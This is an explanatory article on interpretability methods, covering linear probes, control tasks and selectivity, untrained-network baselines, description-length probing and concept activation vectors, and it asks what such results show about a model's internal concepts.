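# Do probes and output-based methods show what a model's internal concepts encode?

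## Activations, concepts and what a claim about them says

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Much of this work is a search for concepts, in which researchers record the numbers a network computes while it processes a text and try to establish whether some of them encode the language of the text, the gender of a person in it, or the truth of a statement. They have to search because, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns. Researchers often state their findings in short sentences, such as "the model represents gender at layer 12". Such a sentence can mean several things, and the evidence for some of them is usually much better than for others.

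### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token starts with a list of numbers, which the network revises in a series of layers. Some components of a layer carry information from one token's list to another's, so the list for "bank" can come to reflect the word "river" earlier in the sentence. Other components transform each list on its own. A token's list at a given layer is called an activation, and in a large model it has thousands of entries. The network uses the activation at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

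In a transformer, the kind of network behind current chatbots, each layer adds its result to the list of numbers it receives instead of replacing it. An activation halfway through the network is therefore the sum of the starting list and the results of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

### Concepts as directions

Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across contexts, such as "a dog" or "the colour red". Researchers have found some neurons that respond to a single concept and stay near zero otherwise. Many others respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, so examining single neurons is a poor way to find concepts.

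The usual alternative is that a concept corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed mixture of all the entries in the list. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8). The activation for "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5), which contains both concepts even though neither entry belongs to just one of them.

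We can recover one concept from the activation by multiplying the activation by the concept's vector entry by entry and adding up the results. For "dogs" this gives 2.0 × 2.6 + (−0.3) × 1.5 = 4.75. If the activation contains only "jump", the same calculation with the "dogs" vector gives 0.66, so a threshold between the two numbers can show whether "dogs" is present. The 0.66 is not zero because the two vectors are not at right angles, which means a detector for "dogs" also responds slightly to "jump".

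In two dimensions, only two directions can be perpendicular, so a third concept's direction would have to overlap with at least one of them. In a list of several thousand entries, a very large number of directions can be nearly perpendicular. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these directions to encode many more concepts than they have entries, with small overlaps between the concepts. This would explain why single neurons respond to unrelated things, although Barez and colleagues note that such neurons can also arise when a network has enough entries for all its concepts.

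The linear representation hypothesis is that an activation *h* is roughly α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where each φ is the direction of one concept and each α is how strongly that concept is present. Under the strong version, directions are the best description of every concept, while under the weak version this is true only for some. The success of linear readers across many models supports the weak version, as do experiments in which researchers add a direction to an activation and the output shifts as predicted. Several documented cases in which the encoding is curved or spread over interacting subspaces are evidence against the strong version.

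Plain addition also loses word order. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same three concepts, so they would get the same sum. McCoy and colleagues argue that networks keep track of order by combining each word with its role in the sentence, then adding these pairs together. Using that scheme, they edited the internal state for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" by moving "clever" from one role to the other, and the network then behaved as if its input had been "the doctor helped the clever lawyer".

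### Reading an activation, and a direction that might mean French

Researchers have four main ways of reading the activations of the network they are studying, called the target model. A probe is a classifier, usually linear, trained to predict a label such as "French" from the activations while the target model stays fixed. A concept activation vector is the direction that separates activations for examples of a named concept from activations for other examples. The logit lens applies the target model's output layer to an activation from a middle layer, which gives a list of likely words. A verbalizer is a second language model that receives the activation and describes it or answers questions about it in sentences.

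Take an invented case. A researcher runs two thousand sentences through a target model, half of them French and half English, and finds a direction at a middle layer on which nearly every French sentence scores high and nearly every English one scores low. The researcher labels the direction "French". At least three readings fit the result:

- The direction stands for French, and would score high on a French sentence without a single accent in it.
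- It stands for accented letters, which are everywhere in written French and rare in English.
- It stands for "not English", and would score just as high on German or Polish.

The three properties almost always occur together in those two thousand sentences, so we cannot tell them apart by getting better accuracy on more sentences of the same sort. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the general point that when concepts vary together in the data, more than one labelling fits.

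### Four claims in one sentence

"The model represents French here" can assert any of the following.

1. The information is decodable: some trained reader can recover from the activations whether the text is French.
2. The target model uses that information to produce its output.
3. The state stands for French, and not for something that tends to accompany French.
4. The word "French" is the right description of whatever the state stands for.

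A probe can decode information that a network doesn't use. Suppose a network classifies film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, and its activation has two entries. The first tracks the reviewer's opinion and the second tracks the language of the review, but the final layer uses only the first. A probe will identify the language perfectly, even though changing the second entry never changes the classification.

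*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of this in real systems, both brains and machines. Neuroscientists can decode the category of an object a person sees from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those signals predict how the person categorises it. Language models encode grammatical properties that their training task did not require. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) records the standard objection that correlations are easy to find. High accuracy also does not single out one direction, since many probes with different directions can reach the same accuracy.

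**Used, but for a different concept.** Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, uses arithmetic to show how this can happen. Let T be 1 if a restaurant review praises the service and 0 otherwise, and let N be the same for the food. Klein compares a score equal to T with one equal to T plus half of N.

| Service | Food | Score = T | Score = T + ½N |
|---|---|---|---|
| bad | bad | 0 | 0 |
| bad | good | 0 | 0.5 |
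| good | bad | 1 | 1 |
| good | good | 1 | 1.5 |

Both scores rank every good-service review above every bad-service one, so both detect good service perfectly. But only the mixed score changes when the food changes and the service stays the same. If a network's final layer computes its output from the mixed score, then information about service can be decoded from a number the network uses, even though that number does not stand for service.

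Klein measured how large the effect is in two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, by building many linear scores from their activations and comparing those that tied for best accuracy. In the training reviews, opinions of food and service agreed nine times out of ten. Rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score by 54 to 83 percent of the gap between good-service and bad-service reviews in Qwen, and by 25 to 63 percent in Gemma. In a second test, on short biographies, swapping the subject's gender moved Qwen's surgeon-or-nurse score by 9 to 42 percent of the gap between the two professions, although nearly all the scores had close to perfect accuracy. When Klein removed the correlation from the training texts, the gender effect almost vanished and the food effect shrank. Because these experiments changed the text and measured the score, they show what a reader of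 activations tracks, but not whether the target model mixes the same concepts in its own computation.

Intervening on a model does not necessarily show which concept a component encodes either. Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance, which means that changing a component changes the model's behaviour, from causal role, which is what the component contributes. Removing a component can cause the same damage whichever of several roles it had, and later parts of the network sometimes compensate for the loss by an amount that varies between inputs. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) therefore requires interventions designed to test a semantic label before applying it to an attention head, a component that carries information between tokens. The paper requires these tests even when the head matters for behaviour, carries decodable information, and can be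 restored to undo the damage from its removal.

A description can be wrong even when the state it describes stands for one definite thing. Suppose that a direction responds to every day of the week, and that the target model uses it to work out dates. Someone inspects the ten highest-scoring inputs, finds that all ten mention Monday, and writes "Monday" as the description. The experiments on the direction may be faultless, but the description is too narrow. Barez and colleagues allow for a worse case, in which a network consistently applies a concept that has no natural human description. Any short phrase for such a concept will be wrong to some degree.

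### Harding's three conditions

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, takes three conditions for representation that philosophers of cognitive science widely endorse and makes each testable by experiment. The set-up divides the target model at the activation under study into an upstream part, which produces the activation, and a downstream part, which computes the output from it. The whole pattern of activations over a set of inputs does the representing, because a single activation carries no information without others to compare it to.

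The pattern must carry **information** about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property Z and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains after observing the activation h. In a collection of texts that is half French and half English, H(Z) is one bit. If the activation always identifies the language, H(Z | h) is zero and the activation carries the full bit. To test for this information, experimenters train a probe to predict the property and measure its average error (cross-entropy loss) on inputs it did not see in training. This error is an upper bound on the remaining uncertainty, so a low error shows that the information is present, but a high error does not show that it is absent, since a better probe may exist. Probing studies also need control tasks, because a very flexible probe can learn the task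 by itself.

**Use.** The system must use that information to do its task. To test this, the experimenter alters the activation to make the property harder to read, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the output gets worse in the expected way. Obscuring the property and leaving everything else unchanged are both difficult. Nobody knows how the downstream part of the system reads the property, so Harding uses probes as a substitute. The intervention must make every plausible probe for the property less certain while barely changing the outputs of probes for other properties.

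The clause about expected damage is needed because erasing a concept can change a model's output in ways unrelated to that concept. For example, a model continuing "the man with the children" might assign 99 percent probability to "is" and 1 percent to "are". If erasing grammatical number brings both to 50 percent, the model was using grammatical number. If the model instead switches to "was" and "were" in the same 99-to-1 proportion, its output may be worse, but the change is unrelated to number.

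**Misrepresentation.** It must be possible for the activation to get the property wrong. In Harding's example, BERT, an early language model from Google, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, possibly because it encodes "waltzes" as a verb. To test this explanation, the experimenter shifts the activation until the probes read "noun", again leaving other properties alone. The explanation holds only if BERT then gives the sentence a higher probability of being grammatical.

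No experiment can meet these conditions in full, because an experimenter can train only some of the possible probes and hold only a finite number of other properties steady. Harding treats the conditions as an ideal that studies approach to different degrees, so support for a claim about representation also comes in degrees. If two properties are so closely correlated that no intervention can change one without the other, it may be indeterminate, even in principle, which of them the pattern represents. This would be the case if a researcher could never shift "French" without also shifting "not English".

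The third condition, misrepresentation, has drawn the most criticism. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024), which asks when a model's internal state counts as a belief, keeps conditions similar to the first two but treats misrepresentation as redundant for its purposes. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the condition using the example of a map of Toronto that shows the highways correctly and everything else wrongly. A driver who keeps to the highways does as well with this map as with a perfect one, so errors in a representation need not cause failures. Yetman instead requires that a state carry information the system can exploit and play a causal part in behaviour that holds up under small changes of circumstance. He also drops Harding's restriction to a single task, arguing that a map should help to explain journeys between any two points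 in the city.

The objection to tying error to failure is fair, and Harding partly concedes it, saying that incorrect representations typically, but not always, make performance worse. There is another reason to keep the condition that a representation can be wrong. If the French direction could never be wrong, its meaning would include whatever made it score high, even English menus full of accents, and the label "French" would exclude nothing.

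### What the later layers do with a state

Jerry Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies it to machine learning. For example, a dog causes a certain state in an observer's brain, and in poor light a horse causes the same state. Correlation cannot explain why the state represents "dog", wrongly applied to the horse, rather than "dog or horse in poor light", correctly applied both times, because the state correlates with both.

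Landau and Keren accept that engineers can use "representation" to mean an internal encoding that a model can use for some operation, which is enough for building systems. They object when someone reports a finding in this sense but draws a conclusion that needs the fuller sense, in which a state has a definite content and can be mistaken. They criticize the claim that, because large models' activations arrange inputs in increasingly similar ways, the models are converging on the structure of reality. Similar arrangement shows that two models sort inputs alike, but it doesn't establish what either model represents.

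Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, draw finer distinctions. They separate whether an internal state carries information from whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a format that later stages could read, and whether those stages actually use it. Useful information can be hard to read. For example, the signal leaving the retina contains the identity of the object in view, but it needs much more processing before anything simple could read that identity. A system can also carry readable information that it doesn't need, as when a rat in a maze has an easily readable record of the texture of the walls but no use for it.

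If representing something required only carrying information about it, a representation could not be wrong, and it would have no definite content. A person wearing glasses that flip the scene reaches the wrong way for a cup, yet their visual states carry as much information about the cup as anyone else's, so on this view they contain no error. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one would represent an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, all at once. Baker and colleagues decline to rank the looser and stricter notions of representation, since each suits some kind of research. That is reasonable as long as a study makes clear which notion its evidence supports. A linear probe shows that information is present in an easily readable format, but not that the model uses it.

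One influential family of theories explains a state's content by looking at its consumers, the parts of the system that use it as input. On this view, a state represents dogs because later processes are set up to respond to it in ways that succeed when a dog is there. Older versions explained "set up to" in terms of biological evolution, which would rule out such content in language models. Landau and Keren follow the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that learning and feedback can also set up processes in this way. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, likewise tie content to a state's place in a working system, meaning both its upstream causes and its downstream effects.

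This account gives interpretability researchers a concrete task, because the consumers of an activation in a neural network are the later layers, which researchers can record and alter as freely as the activation itself. The task is still hard, because the later layers are also made of numbers, and researchers have to work out what those numbers do. The account also cannot distinguish between two properties that occurred together throughout training and that the later layers treat alike.

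Each of the three readings of the French direction would be supported by a different use of it in later layers. Those layers might use a high score to make French words more probable. They might use it only in spelling, to favour "é" over "e". Or they might use it to make English words less probable, whatever language comes instead. The first and last uses are hard to tell apart because next-token probabilities add up to one, so raising the probability of French words lowers that of English words. A researcher who watches only French and English output will see the same change in both cases.

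## Training a probe and ruling out that the probe did the work

Researchers have to find the French direction before they can work out what later layers do with it, and they usually find it with a probe. They start with labeled sentences, say 1 for French and 0 for English. They run each sentence through the target model, choose a layer and a token, and save the activation there as *h*. The last token is a common choice because, in a model that processes text from left to right, only its activation can reflect the whole sentence. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the last token's activation to predict whether sentences are grammatical.

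The researcher then fits a logistic regression, which turns each activation into a probability *p* that the label is 1:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

Here *w* holds one weight for each entry of the activation and *b* is a constant. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a score of 3 gives about 0.95. Fitting the probe means choosing the *w* and *b* that make this quantity as small as possible over *N* training sentences:

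−(1/*N*) Σ [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)] + α‖*w*‖²

The sum grows when the probe gives a low probability to the correct label *y*. The last term penalises large weights, and the researcher picks its strength α by testing several values on a separate set of sentences. The fitted *w* is the direction, and the main result reported is usually the probe's accuracy on new sentences.

Researchers normally repeat this process at every layer. *How Much is Left?* (2026) trains probes to predict how many more tokens a model will write. The error is high in the early layers, falls through the middle of the network, and levels off at around 80 tokens in the upper third.

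Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which studied image classifiers. Language researchers arrived at the same idea at about the same time. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into categories, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99 percent of test images and a probe near the output misclassified 31 percent, and the error fell at almost every step in between. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers, but unlike a thermometer, a probe can learn to do part of the task itself.

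### What accuracy leaves open

Suppose three points on a sheet of paper, not in a line, are each coloured red or blue at random. A straight line can separate the red points from the blue in all eight possible colourings. The same is true of activations on a larger scale. Suppose the target model's activations have 4,096 entries, and the researcher trains a probe on 1,600 of the two thousand French and English sentences after replacing every label with a coin flip. To fit these labels, the probe has to satisfy 1,600 equations, one per sentence, and it has 4,097 adjustable numbers. Unless some of the activations are redundant, a solution exists, and the probe separates the random labels perfectly.

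When tested on the other 400 sentences, the probe will get about 200 right, give or take ten or so, because coin flips follow no rule that carries over to new sentences. Held-out testing therefore exposes memorisation of individual examples, provided that the test examples are new. *Inside the Loop* (2026) uses five queries from each prompt, and in many of its experiments it keeps any one prompt from appearing in both training and test data.

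Testing the probe on held-out sentences doesn't solve most other problems. The same words turn up in training and test sentences, so a probe can memorise words and still do well on the test. A powerful probe can compute the label from other information in the activation. The label may have been just as easy to read from the input before the network processed it. If French and accented letters occur together in the training sentences, they also occur together in the test sentences, as service and food did in Klein's restaurant reviews.

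### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, built a test for whether a probe memorises words. They studied part-of-speech tagging with ELMo, a language model from 2018. In this task, a probe labels each word with one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or adjective. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, including the test sentences. "Dog", for example, might always be tagged as an adverb. Knowing grammar doesn't help with this task, so a probe can only do well by storing which word got which tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

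| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The four probes score almost the same on the real tags but very differently on the random ones. The big probe has room to store an almost complete word list, so its 97.3 percent accuracy on the real tags is weak evidence that ELMo had sorted words by grammar. Restricting a probe's capacity barely lowers its accuracy on the real tags. Hewitt and Liang also got more selective probes by training on fewer sentences or by penalising large weights, but dropout, the method most people were using to keep probes simple, didn't reliably help.

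Selectivity can also change how we interpret a comparison between layers. A linear probe is slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6 percent against 97.2), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because words are easier to identify there, rather than because that layer encodes grammar better.

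The researcher then tests the French probe with a control task, training it on single words in their sentences and flipping a coin to label each word in the vocabulary French or English. "Maison" and "house" might both come up French, and "avec" English. The task uses words because each whole sentence occurs only once, so memorising random sentence labels couldn't help on the test. Suppose a linear probe scores 99 percent on the real labels and 62 percent on the random ones, while a probe with a large hidden layer scores 99 and 94. The large probe could have got its 99 percent from a stored list of French words, so the researcher keeps the linear probe, which could not have done so.

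This is progress, but it doesn't rule out any of the three readings of the direction. Any of the three properties would give 99 percent on these sentences, and none would help predict coin flips, so the selectivity is 37 points whichever reading is true.

A probe can learn the random tags in a control task only if the activation reveals which word it is, so success on the task depends on the activation as well as the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that works by prompting the language model. It scored 74.48 percent on random tags, less than 20 points below its score on real ones. That made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had pointed the opposite way. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to doubt a probe, but it doesn't prove that the probe learned the task itself instead of reading the answer from the activation.

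Recent studies have adapted control tasks to other shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written-out reasoning will succeed when experimenters copy it into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes in the main experiments scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. This is good evidence that the probes detect something besides position. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically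 Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, use selectivity to follow 12 properties through 19 stages of a model's training. For properties of word pairs, such as how often one word follows the other, they assign random values to pairs instead of single words.

Many studies use a weaker control under a similar name, in which they shuffle the labels among examples. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) reports accuracies of 0.69 to 0.91 across 13 models on a three-way label, against an average of 0.332 after shuffling. No probe of any size could predict shuffled labels on new examples better than chance, so the control mostly guards against mistakes such as test data leaking into training. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) assigns a random answer letter to each of 191 multiple-choice questions, which also amounts to subtracting chance. The amount subtracted is too small, because the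 random letters are evenly spread while the real answers are not. A probe that always chose A would be right on 71 of the 191 questions, or 37 percent, and would score about 12 points of "selectivity" without using its input. The paper's main positive result, above 25 points, still holds after correcting for this.

### Untrained networks and raw inputs

A control task tests the probe. Researchers test whether the target model's training contributed anything by running the same probe on a network of the same design with random weights. Probes on these untrained networks can do surprisingly well. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a small network for recognising handwritten digits cut a probe's error from 8 percent to 2 percent before any training. In Hewitt and Liang's tagging experiment, a linear probe reached 96.3 percent accuracy on an untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors,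 within a percentage point of its accuracy on the trained layers.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.) Researchers randomise the network *B* times, train a probe on each version, and count how many of those probes match or beat the probe on the trained network. The p-value is (1 + that count) / (*B* + 1). For example, if four probes out of 100 match or beat it, the p-value is 5/101, or just under 0.05.

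Probes trained to detect whether a film review is favourable did better than guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test found no clear difference between them and probes on random networks at any layer. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of numbers, so the probe itself can learn that "terrible" goes with bad reviews. BERT may still encode opinion, because the experiment used only a thousand sentences and the trained model's advantage was growing in the later layers. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only in the middle layers.

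The same paper repeats a well-known experiment in which probes predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names, but it randomises the layers and keeps the trained word vectors. A probe on those vectors alone explains about 45 percent of the variation in location, and a probe on the output of the random layers still explains about 38 percent. Probes do better on the trained layers than on the random ones, clearly so by the end of the network, but much of the location information is already in the word vectors.

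An untrained network is a hard baseline to beat only when the input reveals the label. In *Inside the Loop*, a network has to follow a chain of links between items, and probes are trained to predict the item reached after each step. No single word of the input contains that answer, and probes on an untrained network score within 0.008 of chance. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searches three language models for activation entries that track groups of related words, and the input vectors partly reveal these groups. With chance at 0.5, scores range from 0.60 to 0.68 in untrained models and from 0.76 to 0.84 in trained ones.

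A check that takes less compute is to train a classifier on the text itself. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) trains one on counts of short character sequences, with no network involved. Such a classifier would distinguish French from English almost perfectly, so the researcher's 99 percent is no evidence that the target model did any computation to recognise French.

Subtracting a baseline's score can also understate what a layer encodes. If a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, as "love" is, a probe on that layer would do worse than one that sees only the word, because most words aren't ambiguous. The subtraction would then give a negative number, even though the layer encodes information that the word alone doesn't provide. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, avoid this by training one probe on the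 baseline alone and another on the baseline and the activation together. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the activation adds. In RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, simple subtraction had suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. With the new method, they found that only the part available from the word itself fades.

### Counting the effort

Limiting a probe's size raises the question of how small is small enough. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) replaces the limit with a measure that counts the probe's complexity in bits. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If their shared probe gives a label probability *p*, sending that label takes −log₂ *p* bits. That is about 0.01 bits when the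 probe is 99 percent sure of the label, and one bit when it is 50 percent sure. But Alice also has to send Bob the probe, and a more complicated probe takes more bits to send.

One way to include that cost is never to send the probe at all. Alice sends a small first block of *t*₁ labels at full price, and both of them train the same probe on it. She uses that probe to send the next block, they retrain on everything so far, and so on to the end:

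*L* = *t*₁ log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*ᵢ(labels in block *i* + 1)

*K* is the number of possible labels and *p*ᵢ is the probability given by the probe trained on the first *i* blocks. If the activations have a clear structure, the probe learns it early and the remaining labels take few bits to send. Alternatively, Alice can send the probe's weights directly, at a precision that depends on how much each one matters.

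Voita and Titov applied this to Hewitt and Liang's tagging tasks, using a large probe with two hidden layers. On ELMo's first layer, the probe was 97.5 percent accurate on real tags and 91.9 percent on random ones. Sending the real tags took 85 kilobits, including the probe's weights, and sending the random tags took 470. Without a probe, sending them would take about 5,100. On the word vectors below that layer, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, 96.3 percent against 93.7, but the random tags still took more kilobits to send, 267 against 163. Eight of ten probe designs were more accurate on random tags than on real ones when given these word vectors, but none gave the random tags a shorter description length. The block-by-block method gave similar numbers.

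Description length also separates trained networks from untrained ones, though less sharply. For part of speech, the code length was 209 kilobits for the trained network and 273 for the untrained one, with accuracies of 97.8 and 95.7 percent. The block-by-block version is easy to adopt because it needs only an ordinary probe and repeated training. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) uses it to compare how efficiently models encode the sound features of different languages. But the researcher still has to choose what kind of probe to train, and a short code doesn't show which of several correlated properties the probe has found.

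### Can an activation contain more than its input?

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, object to limiting a probe's power. If probing measures how much information an activation carries about a label, they argue, researchers should use the best probe available, because a weaker one gives a worse estimate. On this view, there is no difference between a probe learning the task and a representation encoding the answer. They also question penalising probes for memorising, since knowing a language involves a great deal of memorisation.

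They also argue that, by the data-processing inequality, processing a sentence can lose information about a label but never add any. For a sentence *S*, a label *T* and a network *f*, the mutual information *I*(*T*; *f*(*S*)) is therefore at most *I*(*T*; *S*). If the network also gives every sentence a different set of activations, which is a mild assumption, the sentence could in principle be recovered from them, so the two quantities are equal. BERT's activations then contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, so we know the information is there before training a probe.

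The mathematics is correct, but the usual reply is that it measures the wrong thing. Alain and Bengio had already illustrated this with a picture of a lion beside the same image file printed as code. The code contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognise the lion only from the picture. Hewitt and colleagues use the example of an encrypted document, which contains all the information in the readable version. They propose measuring *usable* information instead, which processing can increase. This is how much a specified type of model, such as a linear probe, can reduce uncertainty about the label.

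For example, let *a* and *b* each be 0 or 1 at random, and let the label be 1 when they differ. Together *a* and *b* determine the label, so they carry one bit about it. But the best a logistic regression on *a* and *b* can do is give every case a probability of one half, so the information usable by a linear probe is zero. Now let a layer add a third number, the product *ab*. The label equals *a* + *b* − 2*ab*, which a linear probe can compute perfectly. Usable information rises from zero to one bit, while mutual information stays at one bit. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* that, in learning generally, computation can create information for any observer with limited computing power.

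The two sides are closer than they sound. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes a decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, who split a probe's average loss into three parts:

loss = uncertainty about the label − mutual information + the probe's own error

The uncertainty about the label depends only on the data, so it is the same for every layer. If Pimentel and colleagues are right, the mutual information is also the same at every layer that keeps sentences distinct. Any difference in probe results between those layers must then come from the probe's own error, that is, from how hard the label is to extract. Their experiments support this. In six of eleven languages, they got a lower estimate of part-of-speech information from BERT than from fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. In theory, BERT's activations can't contain less of this information, because they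 determine the word. They attribute the lower estimates to the difficulty of training probes on limited data, and call for a proper definition of ease of extraction.

This reply defends probing but changes what a probing result means. "A linear probe can read the language of the text from layer 12 after 1,600 examples" is a substantive finding about a particular probe, whereas saying that layer 12 "contains" the language is trivially true if the layer loses no information. There is some reason to favor linear probes, because a transformer's components begin by taking weighted sums of the activation and so could easily read what a linear probe can. Testing whether they do read it requires experiments that remove the information and observe the output.

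### When a probe fails

A low score may only mean that this probe couldn't extract the information, as Harding's first condition allows. In the example above, a linear probe given only *a* and *b* fails completely, although they fully determine the label. Information can also be spread over many tokens. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) uses probes to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning it writes before answering. A linear probe scored 31.85 percent on questions where chance is about 25 percent. An attention probe, which learns to weight and combine activations from different tokens, scored 87.98 percent.

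The linear probe alone would have suggested that the answer was barely present in the activations. But the attention probe is more capable and might be working out some answers itself. *Reasoning Theater* checks this by training the same probe on random labels, where it scores 28.24 percent. This test can't rule out that possibility, because random labels give a probe no rule to apply to new questions, so even a probe that could solve the problems would fail. A better comparison would be the same probe trained on an untrained network's activations or on the text alone.

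A negative result is more convincing when a stronger probe also fails. *Refit the Probe* (2026) studies small networks trained on formal tasks such as matching brackets. In one layer, a linear probe scored 0.560 on a two-way label, hardly better than guessing, and a probe with a hidden layer scored slightly worse, at 0.525. A negative result is also more convincing when the same kind of probe succeeds elsewhere. *Inside the Loop* includes networks that never learned to follow the chain of links, and its probes could decode at most the first step in them, and only in the last few layers. The same kind of probe can decode further steps in networks that did learn the task, so its failure here is some evidence, though not proof, that the later steps are missing. The networks that failed the task could still encode those steps in a form that no linear probe can decode.

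## Building a concept vector and finding what else it picks up

A linear probe finds a direction that researchers can use to detect a concept. They can also calculate whether moving an activation slightly in that direction would raise or lower one of the network's output scores. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) turned this calculation into a procedure called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). They developed it on networks that sort photographs into categories, and most later studies that checked it also used such networks.

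### From example pictures to a score

The user defines a concept by collecting positive and negative examples. For "striped", these might be photographs of striped objects and random photographs. The user then trains a linear probe on one layer's activations to tell the two sets apart. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the probe's direction, pointing towards the positive examples. The concept need not be one of the network's own categories, and a small set of examples can be enough. Kim and colleagues used 30 pictures per concept to show that arms matter to the category "dumbbell".

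The next step brings in the network's output. Let *h*(*a*) be the score for "zebra" that the later layers compute from an activation *a*. Its sensitivity to the concept is a directional derivative:

*S* = ∇*h*(*a*) · *v*

Here *v* is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and the gradient ∇*h*(*a*) lists how fast the zebra score changes as each entry of the activation grows. If *S* is positive, a small step along the CAV would raise the zebra score for that picture. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which *S* is positive. A score near 1 suggests a positive influence, a score near 0 suggests a negative one, and a score near 0.5 suggests no consistent influence.

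We can work out *S* by hand if the activation has only two entries. Let the CAV for stripes be (0.6, 0.8), and let the later layers compute the zebra score as *h* = 3*a*₁ − *a*₂². The gradient is (3, −2*a*₂), and its dot product with the CAV is *S* = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2*a*₂ = 1.8 − 1.6*a*₂.

| Zebra picture | *a*₂ | *S* with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | *S* with CAV (0.5, 0.87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
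| B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.63 |
| C | 1 | 0.2 | −0.24 |
| D | 2 | −1.4 | −1.98 |

With the first CAV, *S* is positive for three of the four pictures, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The last column shows *S* after the CAV rotates by seven degrees, as it might after retraining on other negative examples. *S* changes sign for picture C and the score drops to 0.5, which a user would read as no influence. The score counts only the sign of each derivative, so a derivative close to zero matters as much as a large one. According to *α-TCAV* (2026), counting this way can leave the score with a large variance, and averaging over several CAVs takes more computation and gives underconfident scores.

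Any two sets of pictures produce a vector, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times, with new random negatives each time, and keep a concept only if its mean TCAV score differs significantly from 0.5 in a t-test. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) instead compare the scores with those of random vectors, taken from classifiers trained to separate one random batch of pictures from another. Using more random examples also makes a CAV more stable. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that its variance falls roughly as 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of random examples, so quadrupling *N* halves the typical deviation.

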